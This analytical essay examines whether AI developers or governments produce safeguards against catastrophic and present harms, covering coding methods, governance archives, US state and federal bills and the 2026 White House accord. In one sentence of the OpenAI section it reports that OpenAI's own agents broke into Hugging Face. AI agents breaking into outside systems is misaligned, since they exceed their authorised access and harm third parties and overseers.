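This objection is right that the filters refute the exclusive version of the claim. But they don't help much in deciding who produced most safeguards, because there is no natural unit for counting them. One filter may cover violence, drugs and hate symbols, and a company may install it in 20 products, so it could count as one safeguard or many. The same system may also block requests about biological weapons, which would make it a safeguard against both present harm and catastrophe.

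Filters are even harder to verify. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* explains that its image filter gives each label a confidence score, and customers choose the minimum score that counts. Suppose a photo-sharing site checks 1,000 images, of which 100 are violent. With a low minimum, the filter might catch 95 of them but also flag 90 harmless images, while with a high minimum it might catch 60 and flag only five harmless ones. An outsider who knows that the site has a filter still doesn't know which minimum it uses. AWS warns that the filter is not exhaustive and advises customers to measure its accuracy on their own data.

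A filter can also detect a warning sign without preventing harm. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, OpenAI's systems had flagged her posts about gun violence, and the company had banned her account eight months earlier without alerting Canadian police. After the attack, it discovered that she had opened another account. A count of filters would include this one as a safeguard but wouldn't measure whether it prevented harm.

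Some product limits are easier to check because they remove a feature. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that the company would retire tools meant to infer people's emotions, gender or age from their faces and, from 30 June 2023, would cut off existing facial recognition customers who had not been approved. Customers would notice if Microsoft broke that promise. Dated, public restrictions like these can be counted alongside pledges and laws. Ordinary filters are better treated as evidence that the count understates what companies do.

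### The five roles in the three cases

SB 1119 has its own column because the state made its duties binding, whereas companies introduced the earlier chatbot limits themselves.

| Role | Police facial recognition limits, 2020 | Munich accord, 2024 | Company limits for minors, 2025 | SB 1119, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for it | Civil society: protesters, civil rights groups and investors | Unproven | Mixed: families through lawsuits, and state officials and legislators | Mixed: legislators, advocacy groups and OpenAI |
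| Wrote it | Developer: each company set its own limits | Unproven: signatures don't show who drafted it | Developer | Mixed: legislators built on OpenAI and Common Sense Media's framework |
| Made it binding | Developer: on customers, through service terms; nobody binds the companies | Nobody | Nobody at first; state law now covers some of the same ground | State: the legislature and the governor |
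| Carries it out | Developer: Amazon and Microsoft still do, while IBM's position is unproven | Developer: with social media platforms, by their own account | Developer | Mixed: developers and other operators from 2027, with independent auditors later |
| Checks it | Civil society: journalists and a former employee's lawsuit | Mixed: Senator Warner and the Brennan Center asked for reports, without verifying them | Mixed: families sue, courts hear the cases and attorneys general ask questions | State: the attorney general and other public prosecutors, though families can also sue |

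## Counting the cases without choosing only exceptions

Many of the cases so far, such as the child-safety pledge and the limits on police facial recognition, are interesting because they seem to be exceptions to the split. One exception can refute the claim that the split always holds, but finding out whether most safeguards fit it requires counting the ordinary cases too.

Suppose there are 50 AI safeguards in the world, of which 40 fit the split and 10 are exceptions. A reader who sees only those 10 will see nothing but exceptions, although the true share is 20%. The same 10 would be 83% of 12 safeguards, or 2% of 500. Studying them further won't reveal how common exceptions are, because that depends on the cases the reader hasn't seen. This selection bias can also work the other way, since someone who saw only deepfake laws and company safety frameworks would find no exceptions.

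### How to build a fair sample

The researcher first needs a search rule, fixed before anyone knows what it will find. It might cover every AI-specific measure that a frontier developer, an American state or an EU institution adopted between 2019 and 2026. It should list the archives and company websites to search, with their dates. For instance, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) is a numbered release from 16 June, so others could repeat a search of it. The rule must cover companies as thoroughly as legislatures, or gaps in the search will look like inaction by companies.

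Next, a researcher has to decide what counts as one safeguard. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 separate measures from 13 documents, so a researcher could correctly report either 13 safeguards or 831. A workable rule is to count each law, policy or joint pledge once, together with its amendments.

Two people should then code every case without seeing each other's answers. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, because they would often agree by chance. Measures of agreement correct for this:

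corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each coder labels 10 of the 50 safeguards as exceptions, and they give the same answer on 44, or 88%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement corrected for chance, takes chance agreement to be 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, which gives 0.63. Another measure, Gwet's AC1, takes it to be 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, which gives 0.82. The higher figure may overstate how well the coders agree on exceptions, the subject of the study, because they agree on only 7 of the 13 safeguards that at least one of them called an exception.

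### What the existing collections contain

AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that lists the White House commitments as a company document, is the obvious place to look for a fair sample. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes how documents are selected and tagged. One person decides whether a document belongs in the archive. Another applies any of 77 tags, such as those for bias or harm to health, and a second annotator reviews the result. To test the method, two separate pairs tagged the same 21 documents. Their agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.83 overall but ranged from 0.43 to 1 across tags. The test didn't measure how consistently the screeners choose documents, which matters more for selection bias.

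When AGORA launched in July 2024, it had 168 fully annotated documents, 140 of which were all or part of an American federal law or regulation. It has since grown to about 1,000 documents, but its coverage remains uneven. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the archive aims to include all federal AI laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, but collects state laws and most other documents ad hoc. Better coverage of major corporate commitments is still a goal. AGORA also leaves out general laws, such as civil rights and product liability law, even though families have used product liability law against chatbot companies. It therefore omits safeguards from both developers and governments, and nobody knows which it undercounts more.

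A collection with more countries would help. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Machado and colleagues (2026) used a codebook and had outsiders help verify their findings for each jurisdiction.

Even a complete AGORA would not show who produced each document, because it records the issuing authority but has no field for who requested or drafted the text. It also treats voluntary promises inconsistently. It lists the Seoul commitments as "proposed" by a private-sector company and not yet enacted, but lists the similar White House commitments as enacted. A search for enacted documents would therefore find the White House commitments and miss the Seoul ones. AGORA marks parts of the Seoul entry as not yet validated by an editor.

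The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses a language model to sort AGORA's documents by the risks they cover, using a copy of the archive from 23 March 2026. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that hosts AGORA, says researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents before choosing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six documents is a small test for a collection this size, and a fuller validation study is still under way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to credit documents with covering a risk when they only contain language about governance.

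The same project comes close to coding the five roles. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* identifies who proposed each document, who must comply, who enforces it and who monitors it. It defines proposers as those who draft a document, but the final text often doesn't reveal them. A model reading SB 53 could extract from the legislature's findings that companies already had frameworks, but not that the bill lost its audit requirement after industry objected.

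*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant counts. It uses the MIT classifications of 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. A document has "good coverage" of a risk if it describes specific measures against it, typically in at least a paragraph.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
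|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 84 | 32 |
| Toxic content, including CSAM | 38 | 17 |

The federal government thus produced more documents that mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, which seems to contradict the split. Among documents with good coverage, however, the lead shrinks to 40 to 37. Many of the documents are also only proposals. Of the documents in the whole archive that were written as binding law, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies only 43% as enacted and 46% as defunct. The federal count also leaves out the states, which passed most of the American laws on present harm described in earlier sections. Counts for two other risk categories, one covering fraud and the other cyberattacks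 and weapons, are unreliable because Hung and colleagues swapped the two definitions in their appendix. One category appears in 160 documents and the other in 112.

The totals also depend on what counts as one law. Narayanan and Rathinam (2025), in *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, analysed 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from the annual defence authorisation acts, which AGORA divides into separate documents, so Congress passed fewer than 147 separate acts. A single defence act can therefore add more to the count than several states' laws on deepfakes.

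*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) covers a smaller collection but includes more company policies. It scores 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions with enforcement. On alignment and control, Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 and the EU AI Act 1.3. On security and conflict, they averaged 2.3 and 0.5. But Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies both averaged only 0.3 on human and societal risks, and no company policy scored 3 on any risk.

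These scores fit the idea that developers concentrate on catastrophe. But Franklin chose the 21 documents partly for their prominence and relevance to frontier AI, which favours company frameworks over, say, a city's rules on hiring software. The scores also measure how thoroughly a text covers a risk, not who thought of the measures in it.

### Government testing and the South Korean law

Lists of counterexamples usually feature laws, so they tend to overlook governments that test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart both do this. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should consider evaluation results from their home governments and other bodies those governments deem appropriate, and share with them details too sensitive to publish.

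In the British case, the state asked for the testing and carries it out, but depends on developers for access. Google, for instance, gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. The Seoul text does not make access compulsory, so the entry for who made the testing binding is "nobody". The entries for who chose the content of the tests and who checks the institute's work are "unproven". The American programme is also state-run and may also depend on developers' consent, since OpenAI's 2025 letter to Governor Newsom referred to safety agreements between developers and a federal agency. The entries for who asked for the American tests, who wrote them and who checks them are "unproven".

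South Korea's AI Basic Act is another candidate. It is a statute, so the state made it binding, and developers and other companies would have to carry out any duties it gives them. The government would presumably check that they do. It is still unproven who asked for the act's safety provisions and who supplied their content. Establishing this would require comparing drafts and older texts, as was possible for SB 53.

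Because so many entries are unproven, these three cases are better left out of the main count and used afterwards to test how stable its result is.

### All the cases in one table

The table includes every adopted AI-specific safeguard described in the preceding sections that has a clear unit. It leaves out ordinary product filters, which have no such unit, and California's auditor laws, which don't yet require developers to do anything. The number of documents is the count of separate laws, policies or announcements in a row.

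| Safeguard | Harm | Documents | Issued by | Content written by | Made binding by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Both | 1 | Mixed | Unproven | Nobody |
| First three company frameworks | Catastrophic | 3 | Developer | Mixed | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments | Catastrophic | 1 | Mixed | Unproven | Nobody |
| Nine later company frameworks | Catastrophic | 9 | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
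| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Both | 1 | State | Mixed | State |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Both | 1 | State | Mixed | State |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic | 1 | State | Mixed | State |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic | 1 | State | Mixed | State |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic | 1 | State | Mixed | State |
| Chip export controls | Catastrophic, but doubtful | 1 | State | State | State |
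| Export control on model weights | Catastrophic | 1 | State | State | State |
| Limits on police facial recognition | Present | 3 | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| Microsoft's retirement of tools that infer emotion, gender or age | Present | 1 | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| Munich election accord | Present | 1 | Developer | Unproven | Nobody |
| Child-safety pledge | Present | 1 | Mixed | Mixed | Nobody |
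| Company chatbot limits for minors | Present | 4 | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| California SB 1119 | Present | 1 | State | Mixed | State |
| EU ban on nudify tools | Present | 1 | State | State | State |
| Deepfake laws of 2019 in Virginia, Texas and California | Present | 4 | State | State | State |
| Hiring-software laws in Illinois and New York City | Present | 2 | State | State | State |
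| California SB 243 | Present | 1 | State | State | State |
| Federal Take It Down Act | Present | 1 | State | State | State |

The coding is original, and nobody has repeated it independently, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. Most of the 22 rows were chosen because they seemed to contradict the split, and a few because they were the usual evidence for it, so they are not a random sample.

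Some entries simplify what earlier sections found. A law counts as "mixed" if its parts have different origins, so the New York and Illinois laws are "mixed" even though their added duties alone would count as "state". In the last four rows, "state" means only that no older outside source is known, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of drafts. "Nobody" refers to the time when a company or group issued the document, even if a later law covers the same subject.

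### How the answer moves

The next table shows six ways of counting the same cases. It lists safeguards against both kinds of harm only under "catastrophe", and "other" covers cases labelled "mixed", "unproven" or "nobody".

| Way of counting | Catastrophic: developer / state / other | Present: developer / state / other |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, by who issued them | 12 / 7 / 2 | 9 / 10 / 1 |
| Documents, by who wrote the content | 9 / 2 / 10 | 8 / 9 / 3 |
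| Documents, by who made them binding | 0 / 7 / 14 | 0 / 10 / 10 |
| Rows, by who issued them | 2 / 7 / 2 | 4 / 6 / 1 |
| Rows, by who wrote the content | 1 / 2 / 8 | 3 / 5 / 3 |
| Rows, by who made them binding | 0 / 7 / 4 | 0 / 6 / 5 |

Developers account for a majority of the catastrophic-risk safeguards in only one of the six counts, the count of documents by issuer, where they issued 12 of the 21. That majority depends on counting 12 similar company frameworks as 12 separate safeguards. If each row counts once, developers account for 2 of 11 and the state for 7.

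The counts by author bear most directly on the claim that developers supplied the content of catastrophic-risk rules, but the "mixed" label hides much of what developers contributed. Developers wrote at least part of the content in 16 of the 21 documents, or 6 of the 11 rows. The state wrote at least part in 7 documents, each in its own row. Developers are far ahead by document, but the two are almost level by row. Both results are consistent with the history of SB 53, in which legislators used company practice and added duties of their own.

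Counting safeguards by who made them binding always favours governments, because companies can't pass laws. The count still shows that 14 of the 21 documents on catastrophic risk were unenforceable promises when they appeared.

On present harm, governments lead developers in every count but have a majority in only two, both by row. Their real lead is probably larger, because the table includes many company measures chosen as counterexamples but only a few of the ordinary laws. If another 30 US states had passed deepfake laws like Virginia's, including them would raise governments' share of documents by issuer from 10 of 20 to 40 of 50. The count by row would stay the same, because those laws would all go in the existing deepfake row.

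The three omitted cases have the opposite effect on the count for catastrophic risk. If the British and American testing programmes and the South Korean law each count as one state safeguard, developers account for 12 of 24 safeguards and lose their majority. The chip export controls were probably a national-security measure, and if they are also excluded, developers account for 12 of 23 and regain the majority.

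## Whether the split was a temporary phase

A count that combines a company framework from 2023 with a state law from 2026 can't show whether the balance between developers and governments has changed. When Anthropic published the first framework, no law specifically required developers to guard against an AI catastrophe. By early December 2026 such laws were in force in the European Union and California, and two more were due to take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. The split between developers guarding against catastrophe and governments guarding against present harm may therefore have lasted little more than a few years in the early 2020s.

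### Three hypotheses

The split may have been temporary. Companies write the first rules for a new technology because they understand it best and legislatures are slow, and governments take over once they catch up. If this pattern holds for AI, binding rules would come after company policies and grow in number, and legislators would write more of the content themselves as they learn.

The split may instead be a lasting division of labour, in which states enact the rules while developers keep supplying the content and the evidence. If so, new laws should still follow, but their technical core should continue to come from company texts. California's SB 53 divides the work in much this way through its "trust but verify" approach, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend.

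A less flattering possibility is preemption, meaning that companies regulate themselves to avoid law or weaken it. Company promises should then multiply when legislation threatens, legislators should drop or dilute their bills in response, and companies should relax once the danger has passed. (Lawyers also use "preemption" for a federal law that displaces state laws. To keep the two apart, the term for that here is federal override.)

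### What older industries suggest

Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied a similar question in environmental policy. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, they asked whether voluntary agreements by European industries need a "shadow of hierarchy", the possibility that government will intervene. They found that the threat of legislation prompts firms to regulate themselves. But Meyer describes a case in intermodal transport (moving goods by a combination of, say, ship and rail) where the European Commission's threat to legislate did not have the effect the theory predicted, even though it was very credible and public bodies had a fair amount of control over the private rule-making.

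Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain how self-regulation can prevent a law altogether. Campaigning for a law is costly, so the public will do it only if the law's benefit would exceed that cost. Firms can restrain themselves just enough to remove this incentive.

Suppose a pollution law would be worth $100 million to the public and a campaign for it would cost $30 million. If firms voluntarily make cuts worth $75 million, the law would add only $25 million, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The firms avoid a stricter rule, and the public gains $75 million instead of the $70 million it would have gained from the law after paying for the campaign. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out the conditions under which self-regulation benefits some people and harms nobody, counting the costs of influencing policy.

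Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases when the threat grew.

Both theories predict that companies will act under threat, so evidence of a threat behind a company's promise can't distinguish a phase from preemption. We can tell them apart by whether the law passes anyway and how strong it is. Preemption is also much worse for the public if the promise is empty. If the firms in the example delivered cuts worth only $20 million, the public would have given up a campaign that could have brought it a net $50 million.

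The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows how this can happen. Lenox (2004) writes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the industry's trade association launched the programme in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Some argued that membership would make environmental improvement normal practice, while others expected members to exploit the lack of penalties. King and Lenox tested these predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

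The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), which covers this research or a closely related study, reports a sample of 1,500 chemical companies. The researchers controlled for plant size and product type, since a large plant may pollute more than a small one however well its owner runs it. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

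Lenox lists three reasons why such programmes fail. The worst firms may be the keenest to join, members may do less once they have the benefits of membership, and firms that don't join can benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. The Seoul commitments have at least the second problem. Eight of the 20 signatories never published a safety framework, and none of them was penalised.

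Responsible Care became stricter over time. Basta writes in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing* that it later added compulsory audits, although the industry had started it to head off "an avalanche of regulation". None of the three hypotheses predicts that self-regulation will become stricter on its own, but AI companies could follow the same path.

Researchers could study the chemical industry because they had figures for toxic releases, but no comparable figure exists for the catastrophic risk a model creates. It would therefore be harder to discover that AI companies were breaking their promises.

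### Three periods

The table counts the binding rules described in earlier sections that were in force at the end of each period. It lists the EU's systemic-risk rules only under catastrophe, although they cover present harm too. The higher figures for catastrophe include the American chip export controls, which were probably a national-security measure.

| | 2019–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025 to early December 2026 |
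|---|---|---|---|
| First to act on catastrophic risk | The US government, if chip controls count; otherwise none in the count | The White House and seven companies with joint promises, then Anthropic with a framework | The EU, with the first binding duties on developers |
| First to act on present harm | Virginia, on deepfakes | Nonprofits and companies, on precautions against CSAM inside AI products | Families, whose lawsuits over chatbots came before companies' limits for minors |
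| Binding rules against catastrophe | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Binding rules against present harm | 5 | At least 5 | At least 8 |

The last row is far too low as a total for all jurisdictions. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 131 AI bills that American states enacted in 2025 alone, out of 1,134 introduced. CCIA campaigns against a patchwork of state laws, and its count covers AI bills of every kind, but many of these laws presumably concern present harm.

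The phase hypothesis has the order wrong on present harm, where lawmakers acted before companies did. States legislated against deepfakes in 2019, five years before companies and nonprofits agreed on precautions against child sexual abuse material. Companies restricted chatbots for minors after families had sued and legislators had introduced bills.

On catastrophe, company policy came before binding law, roughly as predicted. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and the first binding duties applied almost two years later. But the European Parliament had voted for risk assessment and testing three months before Anthropic's framework appeared, so states had not waited for companies to lead. Part of the apparent phase therefore exists only because passing a law takes longer than publishing a policy.

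The idea of a lasting split fits SB 53 well, because the law's precautions came largely from company frameworks. It fits the later state laws less well, because New York and Illinois added duties of their own. The states have taken over much of the checking, but legislators still leave most technical judgements to companies, including how dangerous a model may be.

The strong form of the preemption theory has held up worst. Twelve companies published frameworks, and legislatures passed laws anyway. The theory of Maxwell and colleagues also requires the public to lose interest, which didn't happen. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in a November 2026 exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Some of them were surely thinking of electricity bills, so the figure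 doesn't measure concern about catastrophe.

A weaker form of preemption is harder to dismiss, because company frameworks may have made a modest law seem sufficient. SB 53 requires much less than the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. But California's legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet industry objections, and there is no evidence that they considered company promises an adequate substitute.

Other state AI bills and laws failed or were weakened in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with self-regulation. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May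 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Neither case supports preemption as defined here, since federal officials opposed the Utah bill and xAI fought the Colorado law in court instead of restraining itself.

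### The federal bills

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that could have ended much of this state activity, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. President Trump then issued an executive order to discourage such laws, partly by making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

A year later the debate had moved from blocking state rules to replacing them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states objected to a three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft. They predicted that the technology industry would use it in court to get state laws struck down.

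On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which developed out of that framework. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees the same day. Like the state laws, it covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of catastrophic risk closely resembles California's. The rest goes well beyond SB 53, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

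- An official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
- Large developers would need an independent compliance audit every year. The category depends partly on spending, so it would include a company that had earned $100 million but spent $2 billion on AI over three years, which California's revenue test would miss.
- The very largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate, with access to unredacted records at any time.
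- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary renewed it.

Most penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day breach could therefore cost $30 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation however long the breach lasts. The maximum for defying an emergency order would be $10 million a day.

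The bill is the best evidence for the phase hypothesis, because it would have officials write minimum standards that SB 53 leaves to companies. Its emergency power is especially strong evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally if its precautions fell behind, and five months later members of Congress proposed giving the government the power to impose a pause. The source of the rules' content also seems to be changing. The thresholds and much of the reporting system resemble state laws. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the draft.

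Developers would still have influence, because frameworks would have to incorporate widely accepted "industry approaches" and best practices along with national and international ones. If the official only restated what companies already publish, the bill would make the division of labour permanent.

It also barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. The word "new" makes the effect on existing laws uncertain, but Trahan's summary names those of California, New York and Illinois as the kind the clause targets. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI.

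At a panel on 1 December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, who had written HB 286, proposed a similar arrangement. He thought states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Different bodies would then still guard against catastrophe and present harm, but both would be governments.

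### What happened to the bills after the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Lau and colleagues relay a *Politico* report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

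The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before new members take their seats in January. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but Trump would still be president, and the revision may cost it Republican support. Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Democrats will control Congress while Republicans hold the White House.

Stricter proposals face the same obstacle. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, as California's vetoed bill would have. Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill and SB 53, won a seat in the House and wants independently verified federal safety standards, with fines for violations.

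### OpenAI's call for national rules

According to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026. It had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but by September 2026 it had supported Illinois's audits and asked California to strengthen SB 53. A developer asking the state to take over fits the hypothesis that the split was a temporary phase. OpenAI had a good reason to change its mind after its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

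The same request could also support federal preemption of state law. The federal bill then before the House would have barred states from adding their own duties, and in August 2025 OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of its own rules. A company can sincerely want a binding national rule and also prefer it to several stricter ones. At the December panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the usual business argument for a single rule, that inconsistent requirements are costly, particularly for small companies.

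Trahan's revision provides a way to tell the two motives apart. A developer that mainly wants binding safety rules should be able to support a federal floor, but one that mainly wants to escape state rules would gain much less from it. OpenAI made its September call ten weeks before the revision, so the call doesn't show which description fits the company.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company would monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, work with an external auditor, and have an independent board committee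 oversee all three layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards.

Of the events of 2026, the accord fits preemption best. It came as demands for regulation were growing, the president called it "self-policing", and it left the standards to the companies. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology evolves. The Biden administration used firmer language in September 2023, when it called its voluntary commitments a bridge to government action.

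But the White House brokered the accord, so it was not simply a company initiative, and there is no evidence of who drafted it. The accord also came after state legislation on audits. Illinois had enacted a yearly audit requirement in July, and California had passed its rules for auditors earlier in September. The phase hypothesis predicts the reverse order, with companies developing a practice and legislators then adopting it. The accord may still bring audits sooner, because those in Illinois don't begin until 2028.

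On 3 December administration officials met the signatories and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that prevent models from getting into systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

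These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 promises, which had none. But hiring an auditor by December 31 commits a company to little if it chooses what the auditor examines and needn't publish the result. Crowell & Moring also warn that the meetings on standards could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Fear of such lawsuits could make companies reluctant to agree on anything demanding.

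If the companies hoped the accord would stop legislation, it had not done so by December. Trahan published a summary of her stricter bill seven weeks after the signing. But the election may have cancelled out any restraining effect, so this is only moderate evidence against preemption.

### Whether three years are enough

A sceptic could object that three years are too few to distinguish a phase from a fluctuation, since the first law covering catastrophic risk from AI models dates from 2024. American policy has fluctuated. Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) recounts that Trump revoked several Biden-era AI directives in January 2025, then published a plan built around winning a global race. By the autumn of 2026 he was signing safety promises with the AI industry.

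The objection is right about the totals. The number of laws in force rises with each new law unless somebody repeals an old one, so a rising total doesn't show that legislators are becoming more active. The number of new laws each year is a better measure, and it doesn't rise steadily. Of the counted laws that regulate developers for catastrophic risk, one dates from 2024, two from 2025 and one from 2026. These laws also aren't independent, because New York copied much of California's text and Illinois seems to have copied New York's first draft.

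The example of Responsible Care also suggests waiting before drawing conclusions. King and Lenox published their study 11 years after the programme began, and the first AI safety framework will not be that old until 2034.

Unlike the totals, a comparison of drafts can show that legislators made company practices compulsory in California and added audits in Illinois. That finding would hold even if no other state ever passed a law. The change from promises to statutes is also harder to reverse than an ordinary policy change. Anthropic could rewrite its framework, but SB 53 will remain in force unless California repeals it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

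Developers' near-monopoly on catastrophic-risk rules is therefore very probably over (about 90% confidence). This is the best-supported part of the hypothesis that the split was a temporary phase. It is much less certain that states will also decide what the rules say. Even if a federal law passes, there is about an even chance that developers will still be choosing the main risk thresholds themselves at the end of 2027.

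### Observations that would separate the hypotheses in 2027

| Event | Expected if it was a phase | Expected if the division lasts | Expected if it was preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress takes up the FRONTIER Act again | It passes a law under which officials write the minimum standards | It passes a law whose standards restate company frameworks | It drops the bill because of the accord, or passes a weaker one that overrides the states |
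| The accord's audits begin | Legislators make similar audits compulsory | Governments rely on audits whose methods companies chose | Legislators cite the audits as a reason to wait |
| New York's AI office writes its first rules | It adds duties that companies never offered | It tells companies to follow industry practice | It adds nothing after companies promise to act voluntarily |
| A major bill fails | Legislators try again, and company policies stay much the same | Companies keep publishing evidence because governments still need it | Companies weaken their promises |

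Some of the evidence will arrive early. The federal Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February. A recommendation to write the accord into law would favour the phase hypothesis, while a recommendation to rely on the accord instead would favour preemption. Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to bring his frontier bill back in the coming session. If it fails again because of another letter from the White House, that would reveal little about self-regulation, but if legislators reject it because companies have already hired auditors, that would be the clearest evidence yet for preemption.
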